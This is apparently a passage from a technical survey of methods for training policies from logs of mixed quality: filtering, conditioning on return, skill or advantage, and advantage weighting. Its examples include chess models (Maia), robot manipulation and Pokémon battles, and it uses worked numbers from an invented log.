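They offer a hypothesis that would reconcile their results with those on toxic text. Precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, comes from a few documents, so a model can't reconstruct it once they are removed. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge, and a model can pick them up from many sources. The evidence fits this hypothesis, but nobody has tested it by applying the same filter to a piece of knowledge and a tendency in the same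 model.

If the hypothesis is right, removal is the best choice for rare, precise knowledge that users cannot easily supply. Keeping bad examples makes more sense when the model has to recognize bad conduct and someone will correct its behavior later. Keeping them is riskier when developers publish the model's weights, because the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic before correction than the one trained without it, and anyone who has the weights can skip the correction.

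Adding examples works best when the log has few examples of good conduct in the situations that matter, because a filter can only change the proportions of what the log already contains. But whoever writes the new examples must already know what good conduct is. In the invented log, adding 420 episodes of steady play would raise the clone's success rate to 63.7%, the same rate reached by keeping only the successes. The outcome filter did not require anyone to know beforehand that steady play was the better choice.

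## Conditioning on outcome, skill or estimated advantage

Conditioning keeps the records that a filter would discard and labels each one with its quality, so the model learns how people act when they lose as well as when they win. The label can describe the outcome of the episode, the skill of the person acting, or the estimated advantage of the action. Developers have tried this method on *StarCraft II* replays and web text.

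### Asking for a high return

A model conditioned on outcome is a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,g)$, where $g$ is the return of the trajectory that the record came from. Training uses the ordinary cloning loss. At use, someone supplies a target return $f(s)$ in place of $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what the best such model does. With unlimited data, it learns how often people chose each action in the trajectories that ended with the requested return. By Bayes' rule, this is

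$$\pi_f(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g=f(s)\mid s,a)}{P(g=f(s)\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the mixture in the full log. The formula is the one for filtering, with "reached the requested return" in place of "passed the filter".

In the invented log, requesting a return of 1 therefore gives the same policy as keeping only the successes. That policy is 59% steady and succeeds 63.7% of the time. Requesting a win in a long game is also as weak as filtering for wins.

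The two methods start to differ when one network has to learn many situations from limited data. The filter in the example trains on 568 episodes and the conditioned model on all 1,000. The 432 failures add nothing here, but in a real log a lost game still shows how openings develop and which replies are common. If a network uses the same parameters for wins and losses, what it learns from the losses can help it model the wins. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to beat filtering when the low-return trajectories contain such useful information. But they also note that a conditioned model must learn a different policy for every possible return and may need to be larger.

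Conditioning on a low return can also make a model play badly, which might suit someone who wants an easier opponent. A model trained on the invented log and conditioned on a return of 0 would choose steady 19% of the time and succeed 48% of the time.

### Requests that reward luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that conditioning a policy on a high return works under three assumptions. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

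- From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha_f$ of the logged trajectories reach the requested return.
- Every action has one normal result, and the probability of any other result is at most $\epsilon$.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward received, so a player who asked for 10 and has earned 4 now asks for 6.

If $J(\pi_f)$ is the return the model can expect to earn, then

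$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\le\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2$$

The left side is the gap between the return the user asked for and the return the model achieves. When outcomes don't depend on luck, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the gap disappears. Asking for the best achievable return then produces an optimal policy, as long as some trajectories in the log achieved that return.

A little luck is enough to make the guarantee useless. For a 100-step episode and a target that one trajectory in ten reaches, the bound is $120{,}000\,\epsilon$. Guaranteeing a shortfall of less than 10 points out of a possible 100 would require $\epsilon$ to be below 1 in 12,000 at every step. In the invented log, $\epsilon$ is 0.4 because a gamble normally fails but succeeds 40% of the time. The bound is then 1.5, even though no return can exceed 1. The actual gap is $1-0.637=0.363$.

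Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which asking a model for a high return goes wrong. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, another gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, and people choose each half the time. Every trajectory with a return of 1 contains the risky action, so a model asked for 1 always takes the risk. It gets 0.1 on average, when the safe action would have given it 0.9. Similarly, if a chess player can choose between a guaranteed draw and an unsound attack that wins three games in ten and loses the rest, a model asked for a win will choose the attack.

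Asking for a more modest 0.9 solves that example by selecting the safe action. But no request is good enough when every episode ends in either 0 or 1. Suppose people choose a good action 10% of the time and it succeeds 90% of the time, while they choose a bad action 90% of the time and it succeeds 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half the successes, so a model asked for success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the log and 90% if it always chose the good action.

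### Good parts of different trajectories

Conditioning on return can fail even when nothing depends on luck. Suppose some episodes start at A. Half of these move to C, where the player makes a bad choice, and every episode from A scores 0. Other episodes start at B and also move to C, where the player makes a good choice and scores 1. The best plan from A is to go to C and make the good choice. The log contains both steps of this plan but no episode that combines them, so it has no examples of a player starting at A and scoring 1 for a model to learn from.

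Dynamic programming, the usual approach in reinforcement learning, handles this case well. It estimates the value of being at C from all the records that pass through C, then works backward to A. Giving the conditioned model a memory of earlier states can make it worse, because everyone in the log who reached C from A chose badly there.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simulation of this problem in which a point had to get around a wall. A simple network conditioned on return did almost as well as the methods based on dynamic programming. Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that takes the whole history as input, failed completely. When the log also included many trajectories that left the start in the wrong direction, the simple network failed too. In the easier version, it had just followed the most common behavior until it reached a place where the requested return led it toward the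 goal.

High returns may also be too rare to learn from. In another of their examples, a player first chooses between two branches. Each correct step earns 1 point on the better branch and 0.5 on the worse one, and a wrong step ends the scoring. People get each step right 10% of the time on the better branch and 50% on the worse. A score of $k$ takes $k$ correct steps on the better branch, with probability $0.1^k$, or $2k$ correct steps on the worse branch, with probability $0.25^k$. Any score that both branches can reach is therefore more common on the worse one, and conditioning on it makes the model choose the worse branch.

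Only a score above $H/2$ identifies the better branch, because the worse branch cannot score that high. The probability of such a score is at most $0.5\times10^{-H/2}$, or one trajectory in 20 billion for an episode of $H=20$ steps. Dynamic programming instead needs examples of each individual step, which are common.

The same thing happened in a simulation with 100 random walks that had to end in a goal area. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no walk had a positive return, and neither return-conditioned model learned to get one. When the reward rose gradually toward the goal, both models did well.

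### Safer requests

Requesting a return higher than any in the log forces the network to extrapolate, and nothing in its training determines what it will do. Users can avoid such requests, but conservative conditioning also trains the network to handle them. It takes the best trajectories, raises their return labels above any in the log, and keeps the recorded actions as the training targets. The network then responds to an excessive request with behavior close to the best in the log.

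Paster, McIlraith and Ba proposed a different label for cases where luck affects the return in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). They group trajectories so that knowing the group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond, and label each trajectory with its group's average return. The label then reflects what the person did rather than their luck. In the example where the safe action always returns 0.9, that action gets the label 0.9 and the risky one gets 0.1, so requesting the highest label selects the safe action. In the invented log, the labels are 0.8 for steady and 0.4 for gamble. A model asked for 0.8 always plays steady and succeeds 80% of the time.

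Neither change lets the model combine parts of different trajectories. The averaged label also has to be learned, and real trajectories are harder to group than two actions.

### Asking for a strong player

A chess rating summarizes many games, so luck affects it much less than it affects a single result. A model conditioned on the player's rating can imitate players of any strength in the log. In the invented log, conditioning on high skill gives the same 76% success rate as keeping only the skilled players' episodes.

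The best-known models of this kind began with Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They adapted the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing itself, and trained it to predict human moves on Lichess. Maia was a set of nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in its band. Strictly speaking, this was an actor filter applied nine times, since no model received a rating as an input.

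*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one. The model receives the position and both players' ratings, which are sorted into 11 categories and affect which features of the position the network attends to. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million games. They oversampled games between players of unequal strength, which are rare but show how people play against much better or worse opponents.

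The table gives the percentage of human moves that each model predicted correctly. It includes Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, for comparison.

| Model | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Maia trained on 1100s | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Maia trained on 1500s | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
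| Maia trained on 1900s | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Each of the original models was best at predicting the moves of players near its own level, while Maia-2 was the most accurate for all three groups. No model could get close to 100%, because people of equal strength choose different moves and the same person may choose differently on another day. Tang and colleagues also trained a version of Maia-2 on the original models' data. It averaged 52.7%, so most of the improvement came from the design and the rest from additional games.

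A single model also gives a more believable picture of how people improve. The nine original models learned independently, so in a given position the 1300 model might play the right move, the 1400 model blunder and the 1500 model play the right move again. The probability of the correct move rose at every step in rating in only 1% of positions with Maia, compared with 27% with Maia-2. Changing the player's rating in Maia-2 changed its move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%.

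Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced a more accurate model, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and also receives the previous seven positions. In a collection of fast Lichess games, it predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia models. *UniMaia* (2026) accepts a request in words, which can mention ratings, the opening and the time limit.

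Other models imitate one person instead of a rating group. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individual players by starting from what the model has already learned about similar players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that this adaptation takes about 20 games, whereas a 2022 method needed at least 5,000 and was ineffective with 1,000. *Matilda* also describes a similar network for the board game Go, which users can condition on a player's strength and the era in which the player lived.

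### Imitating a strong player and playing well

A model can predict strong players better without playing much better itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the models trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. The 1100 model agreed with the deep-searching version of Stockfish 42% of the time, and the 1900 model 46%. A difference of 800 rating points therefore changed about a third of the moves but raised agreement with the engine only slightly. Agreement is a crude measure, since many positions have several good moves and one blunder can decide a game, but the models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the engine.

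The conflict between playing well and imitating people is clearer when a model uses search. Chess programs owe much of their strength to search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search corrected some of the mistakes that Maia was supposed to reproduce.

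Training data matters more here than the choice of network. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3 and for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from games against itself. The design raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Maia-3, which was trained on human games, became the best predictor of human moves, including bad ones.

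A request for skill also has a ceiling. Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or higher into one category, so its highest setting imitates the average of a group that runs from strong club players to world champions. Maia-3 instead represents a rating $k$ as a blend of two learned vectors:

$$e_k=\left(1-\frac{k}{5000}\right)e_{\text{weak}}+\frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

A user could enter a rating of 4000, and the formula would produce an input for it. But no human has ever played at that level, so the log contains no evidence of what such a player would do. Conditioning on a return that nobody has achieved raises the same problem.

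*Playing Dumb* reports that Maia-2 still holds information about good moves when it imitates weak players. Retraining only the final layer, about 8% of the model's parameters, raised its share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The experimenters had selected positions that the model could already solve at its highest setting, so the retraining recovered existing ability and did not take the model beyond it.

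The two studies of Maia-2 reached different conclusions about how the rating input works. Tang and colleagues could read Stockfish's evaluation of a position from the network more accurately when they set a higher rating, which suggests that the network represents less about the position when it imitates weak players. *Playing Dumb* reports reading 172 simpler concepts, such as whether a piece is under attack, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Perhaps the rating affects how the network represents overall judgments of a position but not the simpler facts behind them.

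A rating is assigned to a person, so a grandmaster's best move and worst blunder get the same label. Telling them apart requires labeling each action.

### Labeling each action as good or bad

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied this idea on a large scale with a model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The model receives camera images and a written instruction, and controls a robot's two arms. Its training began with tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many tasks and robots.

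A second network, the value model, takes the same images as input and predicts how many steps remain before the task is complete. It treats a failure as if a very large number of steps remained. The system evaluates an action by comparing the prediction at that moment with the prediction 50 steps later. If the predicted number of steps has fallen by more than 50, the action has a positive advantage. If it has risen, for example because the robot dropped something, the advantage is negative.

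The system converts this number into either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and adds that phrase to the instruction. The model trains on everything, including failures, but always receives the positive phrase when the robot is in use. During later training on specific tasks, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold between the phrases so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10% so that only the fastest progress qualified.

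Accurate advantages would solve the problem in the invented log. Every steady choice would be labeled positive and every gamble negative, so a model conditioned on the positive label would always play steady and succeed 80% of the time.

The estimates in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ would not be accurate enough to do this, because they include any luck within the 50 steps. In the invented log, the outcome follows immediately, so every success would look good and every failure bad, and the model would be back at 59% steady. The method suits long tasks better. These tasks take minutes, while 50 steps last about one second at 50 actions per second, so most of the luck comes after the 50 steps, and the value model averages over it.

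### What the robots gained

After the initial training, the robot practiced each task. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and operators sometimes took over to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues then retrained both networks on the enlarged dataset. They measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

Practice more than doubled the robot's throughput at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with a version that had learned only from demonstrations. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Throughput for folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections. In another test, the robot often left a shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

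These gains come from the new data as well as the labels, so they don't measure how much conditioning would gain from a fixed log. Amin and colleagues came closer to measuring that on the T-shirt task, where they used the same practice data to train one model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and another with a method that weights actions by their advantage. Both had far lower throughput than the conditioned model. The advantage-weighted model succeeded fairly often but worked slowly. Its starting point may have hurt its performance, since the initial training had not included advantage labels.

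### Sharpening the request

A model that has learned to respond to a label can exaggerate its response. During training, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ receives no label 30% of the time, so it also learns the ordinary mixture of good and bad behavior. At use, the system can compare the two predictions and move further in the direction in which they differ. This technique is called guidance:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\text{good})}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

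The policy is a plain clone when $\beta=0$ and the conditioned model when $\beta=1$. Larger values favor the actions whose share of good behavior is highest relative to their share of all behavior. If the advantages behind the labels are correct, the policy does at least as well as the one that produced the log.

If the label in the invented log is just success, each increase of 1 in $\beta$ doubles the odds of steady, because successes are twice as common after steady as after gamble.

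| $\beta$ | Chooses steady | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 59% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 74% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 92% | 76.8% |
| Very large | 100% | 80.0% |

Lowering the temperature of a clone has the opposite effect on this log, because it amplifies the most common action, which is the gamble, whereas guidance amplifies whatever distinguishes successes from the rest. Guidance also helps in the earlier example, where a rare good action succeeds 90% of the time. With $\beta=2$, the model chooses that action 90% of the time instead of 50%. But guidance can't correct a bad request. If someone asks for a return of 1 and only the risky action can produce it, the model still chooses that action at every positive value of $\beta$.

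Robots can move in a continuous range of ways, and strong guidance can push their movements to the edge of what the model has learned. Amin and colleagues found that this made the movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on a strict threshold for the positive label and used moderate guidance, with $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5, where it was useful.

### When the labels are wrong or the model ignores them

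Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested advantage labels on a small log of deliberately mixed quality. For each of two tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key on a hook, they recorded 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that contained mistakes followed by recoveries. When they checked their version of the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ labels on separate recordings of bowl stacking, 98% of the moments labeled good were good, but 29% of the good moments were labeled bad. Such errors teach the model to avoid useful actions.

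Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to the use of a threshold, since two slightly wrong predictions of progress can put the difference between them on the wrong side of it. They trained a classifier to assign the label directly from two images. They took its training examples from the ordinary demonstrations and labeled a pair "good" if the second image was more than 30 frames later than the first. The anchor assumption is that a competent person's later situations are better than their earlier ones. The classifier reduced the share of good moments labeled bad from 29% to 21%.

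They also suspected that the label had little influence on the robot model. A phrase in the instruction has to pass through a large language network before it can affect the movement, so they fed the label directly into every layer of the part that generates movements. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 30 attempts.

| Training | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
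| Cloning, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Threshold labels, given as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Classifier labels, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Classifier labels, given directly | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The difference between the last row and plain cloning is too large to be chance. The gains from the steps in between are less certain. For key hanging, the classifier was barely more accurate than the threshold method, so the rise from 8 successes to 12 may be mostly luck. Wang and colleagues say that their results don't establish a separate benefit for each change. They did not train a clone on only the moments that the classifier labeled good, so the experiment doesn't show whether conditioning was better than filtering.

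Another test supports the idea that models can ignore text labels. A single policy had to perform three tasks and received each task's name as text. Its success rates were 0%, 27% and 0%. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the task directly to the movement layers, the rates rose to 73%, 80% and 50%.

Human corrections create a different labeling problem. Amin and colleagues automatically labeled them as good, which is reasonable if the operator is an expert with convenient controls. *ROVE* (2026), from a team led by XPENG Robotics, studied a humanoid robot with complex hands. Operators took control by moving their own bodies, usually when the robot was already close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled a hand back or spent time adjusting to the robot's position. On both tasks the team tested, a policy trained to imitate all the corrections did worse than one trained only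 on the original demonstrations.

ROVE divides each correction into an adjustment phase and a recovery phase, and labels the end of the adjustment as a failure when training the value model. The value model gives extra weight to the better outcomes seen from each situation, so that many clumsy attempts don't give a recoverable situation a very low value. Actions in the top 30% by advantage get the good label. Over three rounds of practice, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

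The team also compared conditioning with filtering, which *ALIGN* did not do. They used the same value model to discard actions with a low advantage and cloned the rest. Conditioning had the higher average success rate over the two tasks, which suggests that the bad examples were useful. It may have done better partly because ROVE's guidance compares the good label with the bad label instead of with no label. A model that never trained on bad actions can't make this comparison. In the invented log, ROVE's guidance would multiply the odds of steady by 6 for each increase of 1 in $\beta$, whereas ordinary guidance multiplies them by 2.

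The results depended on how the team built the labels. On the whiteboard task, judging actions over 50 steps instead of 16 lowered success from 80% to 65%. Moving the penalty to the start of the correction, so that the operator's hesitation counted as part of the recovery, lowered it further to 50%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so each drop is a difference of three attempts and could be chance. But the direction of the drops makes sense, because a value model that emphasizes the best outcomes will also overvalue any bad behavior mislabeled as the beginning of a success.

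## Weighting records by how good they seem

A threshold on the advantage, such as the one that sets the labels for $\pi^*_{0.6}$, treats a slightly helpful move the same as a very helpful one. Weighting also uses the size of the estimated advantage to set how much each record counts in the cloning loss.

### Where the weights come from

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the usual weights from the goal of improving on the logged behavior as much as possible while staying close to it. Staying close makes sense because a log contains little evidence about actions that people rarely took.

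Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the logged policy, the mixture that a plain clone learns. In one situation, the problem is to choose $\pi$ so as to

$$\text{maximize}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\le\epsilon$$

The first sum is the new policy's expected advantage. The second is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the log, which may not exceed $\epsilon$. The standard solution puts a price $\eta$ on divergence and a second price $\kappa$ on the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, a small change in any probability gains nothing:

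$$A(s,a)-\eta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}+1\right)-\kappa=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The price $\eta$ acts as a temperature. A loose limit on divergence means a low temperature and a strong preference for good actions, while a tight limit keeps the policy near the log. To train a network toward $\pi^*$, Peng and colleagues use the cloning loss with a weight on each record:

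$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

In the invented log, steady's advantage is 0.4 higher than gamble's, so each steady choice gets $e^{0.4/\eta}$ times the weight of a gamble. The effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average.

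| Weighting | Steady counts, relative to gamble | Chooses steady | Succeeds | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42% | 56.8% | 1,000 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 52% | 60.8% | 961 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 3.8 | 73% | 69.3% | 713 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 54.6 | 97.5% | 79.0% | 441 |
| Positive advantage only | gamble counts 0 | 100% | 80.0% | 420 |

The last row is the binary version, which filters single actions instead of whole episodes by giving weight 1 to actions with a positive advantage and 0 to the rest. With only two actions, it looks like the low-temperature limit of exponential weighting. When there are more, it keeps every above-average action in its original proportions, while exponential weights concentrate on the single best action in the log as the temperature falls.

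Subtracting $V(s)$ scales all the weights within one situation equally, so it matters only when one network has to learn many situations. Suppose a chess program weighted moves by $e^{R/\eta}$, where $R$ is the expected return without the subtraction and the temperature $\eta$ is 0.1. A careless move that leaves an 80% chance of winning would count 148 times as much as the best move in a bad position, which leaves a 30% chance. The network would mostly learn how people play when they are already winning. Peng and colleagues found that the subtraction improved results considerably in their experiments.

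### Estimating the advantage

Logs record returns at best, so the advantage must be estimated with a model. Peng and colleagues fit a value network to the recorded returns by least squares, so that it predicts the average return from each situation. They then estimate each action's advantage by subtracting this prediction from the return that followed the action.

With raw returns, luck distorts the weights, just as it distorts advantage labels. At a temperature of 0.1, a success in the invented log counts about 22,000 times as much as a failure, whatever the player chose, and the policy again chooses steady 59% of the time. Reaching 97.5% requires averaging the returns for each action before taking the exponential. Peng and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by replacing part of the recorded return with the value network's predictions from later steps. They also cap the weights, because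 a few very large ones can make training unstable.

Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, preferred to learn $Q(s,a)$ directly because raw returns undervalue good moves in poor data. A weak player usually follows a good move with a blunder, which lowers the return. A network learns the value of each action from the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the next situation. The advantage is the value of the recorded action minus the average value of a few actions drawn from the policy in training.

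The weights depend exponentially on these estimates, so a small error can change a weight a lot. At a temperature of 0.1, overestimating an advantage by 0.2 multiplies the weight by 7.4. But keeping the policy close to the log limits the effect of such errors. Suppose one person in the invented log tried a third action once and happened to succeed. Its estimated success rate would be 100%, so a program that always took the action with the highest estimated value would choose it every time. The weighted policy would choose it 1.7% of the time.

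The temperature is hard to set in advance. Grigsby and Qi tried nine combinations of temperature and scaling on three simulated robots. The best combination for a walking robot scored 4,509 points. On a hopping robot, the same combination scored 26, while the best one scored 3,622. They used the binary filter for the rest of their experiments.

Small errors can change which records that filter keeps, because many of the estimates are close to zero. The value networks also typically rated more than half the records negative, and sometimes 90%, so the policy learned from only a small part of each training batch. Grigsby and Qi therefore sampled high-advantage records more often. With this change, they trained strong policies on some tasks from logs in which poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1.

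### Crediting the choice for the player's skill

An accurate average can still mislead. Suppose the invented log is changed so that skilled players succeed 80% of the time and unskilled players 45%, whatever they choose.

| Player | Steady: successes / episodes | Gamble: successes / episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 144 / 180 | 16 / 20 |
| Unskilled | 108 / 240 | 252 / 560 |
| All | 252 / 420 (60%) | 268 / 580 (46%) |

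In the pooled log, steady choices come out 14 points ahead, although the choice makes no difference. Skill confounds the comparison because it affects both what people choose and how well they do. More data of the same kind would only make the false estimate more precise. Weighting at a temperature of 0.1 would raise the share of steady choices from 42% to 74%.

This error is harmless if the choice doesn't affect the chance of success. But suppose gambling raised everyone's chance of success by 5 points. Gambles would then succeed 51% of the time in the pooled log, still well below the 60% for steady actions, so a learner trained on the weighted records would favor the worse action. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A chess opening could likewise look strong only because masters like it.

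The remedy is to compare players with others of equal skill. If the value network's input shows that a player is skilled, the network predicts 80%, and neither choice has an advantage. For this to work, the log must include a rank, a username, or enough earlier moves to infer the player's level. Matchmaking also helps, because players who face opponents of equal strength win about half their games at any level.

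Peng and colleagues considered a similar problem, since their training data came from successive versions of one program. They thought there would be too little data to fit a separate value network to each version, so they used a single average. Compared with that average, all of a better version's actions tend to look advantageous, including its mistakes. Weighting then partly becomes a filter for better actors, which may still help, but it no longer separates an expert's good moves from the bad ones.

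### Half a million Pokémon battles

*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents Metamon, the largest recent test in this field of weighting records in a human game log. The log comes from battles on the website Pokémon Showdown, where two players choose their moves at the same time, chance affects the results, and each player sees the other's team only as it comes into play.

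The site's replays show only what a spectator saw, which is less than either player knew. Grigsby and colleagues therefore replayed each battle and collected everything it revealed about a player's team. They filled the remaining gaps from usage statistics and inserted the completed team into the earlier turns. This gave them 475,000 battles, or about 950,000 trajectories, one per player in each battle. The guesses can be wrong, and a player may have chosen a weak move because the stronger one in the reconstruction was never available.

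They trained networks with 15, 50 and 200 million parameters. One objective was plain imitation. The other three weighted the same data by estimated advantage:

- exponential weights, with a cap;
- binary weights, which keep only actions with a positive advantage;
- binary weights plus a term that pushes the policy toward actions the value network rates highly, whether or not anyone took them.

All three formulas did better than plain imitation against a common opponent at every size, and their results barely differed. The choice of formula seems to have mattered much less here than in the 2021 robot tests.

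Weighting helped partly by compensating for errors in the reconstructed data. When a sleeping or paralyzed Pokémon could not act, the replay did not show which move its player had chosen, so Grigsby and colleagues filled it in with an early, fairly weak imitation model. Better guesses later lifted the smallest plain clone above the largest one, though still below the weighted models. The weighted models did not noticeably change, presumably because they had already learned to discount the bad moves.

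Grigsby and colleagues then entered their models in ranked battles against people who did not know they were playing a program. The largest model trained only on the human log with exponential weights was an intermediate player, with an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. The best later model reached 64% to 80% and ranked in the top 10% of active usernames.

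Most of the later model's roughly 5 million trajectories came from programs playing one another, and only about 1 million came from humans. Grigsby and colleagues deliberately gave the programs odd teams so that the model could distinguish practice opponents from real ones. When they instead used realistic teams and recent versions of the same model, the resulting model played every opponent as if facing an earlier version of itself. It beat its predecessor in 59% to 64% of games but did not improve consistently against humans. The final model also had a more accurate value network, which made the binary filter stricter, so its rise on the ladder reflects several changes besides self-play.

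The reward also affected the models' conduct. It was mostly for winning but included small bonuses for recovering health, and the models prolonged hopeless battles with healing moves. They also never conceded, which human opponents can find frustrating. The value estimates were accurate enough that Grigsby and colleagues could use them to make the program forfeit lost positions automatically.

### When weighting should beat cloning

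Weighting can improve on a clone only where the log shows people acting differently in similar situations and the value model can distinguish the results. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) report in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* that if every record comes from an expert, no method can guarantee a better worst-case result than cloning. If a log contains many complete trajectories that went well, cloning only those is often enough.

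The case for using values is strongest when good decisions are scattered over long episodes. Offline reinforcement learning estimates values from a fixed log and improves the policy without new trials. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that using this method on sufficiently noisy data could even beat cloning an expert, especially on long tasks. The Pokémon results from 2025 fit this pattern, since the battles are long and the players' skill varies widely.

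But weighting by values estimated from the log improves a policy by only one step, and that step can go in the wrong direction. Suppose a player can take a safe route worth 0.5 or enter a position where one action scores 1 and all others score 0. Only one in ten logged players chooses the right action there, so the position's estimated value is 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the weighted policy learns to choose the right action in that position more than 99% of the time. But it also learns to avoid the position, because the estimate of 0.1 reflects the logged players' choices there rather than its own.

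Estimating the values again for the new policy fixes this, and Grigsby and Qi's networks do so continually. But each round of estimates builds on the errors of the last. Kumar and colleagues describe tests on seven Atari games in which a carefully tuned method with repeated steps of improvement significantly beat cloning. A single step was sensitive to its settings and did not significantly beat cloning.

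### Weights from a small trusted set

A few trusted demonstrations make it possible to weight records even in a log with no rewards. DWBC, a method from 2022, trains a discriminator, a classifier that compares the trusted set with the log, and gives more weight to records that look trustworthy. This resembles the classifiers that filter web text, except that the log also contains good records, which an ordinary classifier would learn to give low scores.

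DWBC corrects for this by subtracting the good records' expected share of the loss. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) gives the discriminator's loss as

$$p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log c]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[-\log(1-c)]-p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log(1-c)]$$

where $c$ is the score and $p$ is a setting that plays the part of the good records' share of the log. The last two terms together estimate the loss on the bad records alone. With skilled play as the trusted set and $p=0.2$, the best score in the invented log is $180/420=43\%$ for steady and $20/580=3\%$ for gamble. These are the proportions of each choice that skilled players made.

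A clone weighted by these scores would play steady 90% of the time, as the skilled players do, and succeed 76% of the time. So this kind of weighting copies the trusted people, including their occasional gambles, whereas a clone trained with advantage weights can outperform them. Its benefit is that a few trusted examples can be enough to find many similar records to learn from. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* also extends the method to known bad records by training a second discriminator and subtracting its score.

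DWBC gives the discriminator the policy's probability for each action and trains the two together. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) argues that the resulting score does not necessarily measure how typical a record is of the trusted set. DemoDICE, also from 2022, computes a target distribution that resembles the trusted behavior without departing too far from the whole log, and weights each record by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability in the log. In the 2023 paper's experiments, DWBC and DemoDICE each did well on only one of two kinds of mixed data. A simpler ratio, estimated by a separately trained classifier, worked on both.

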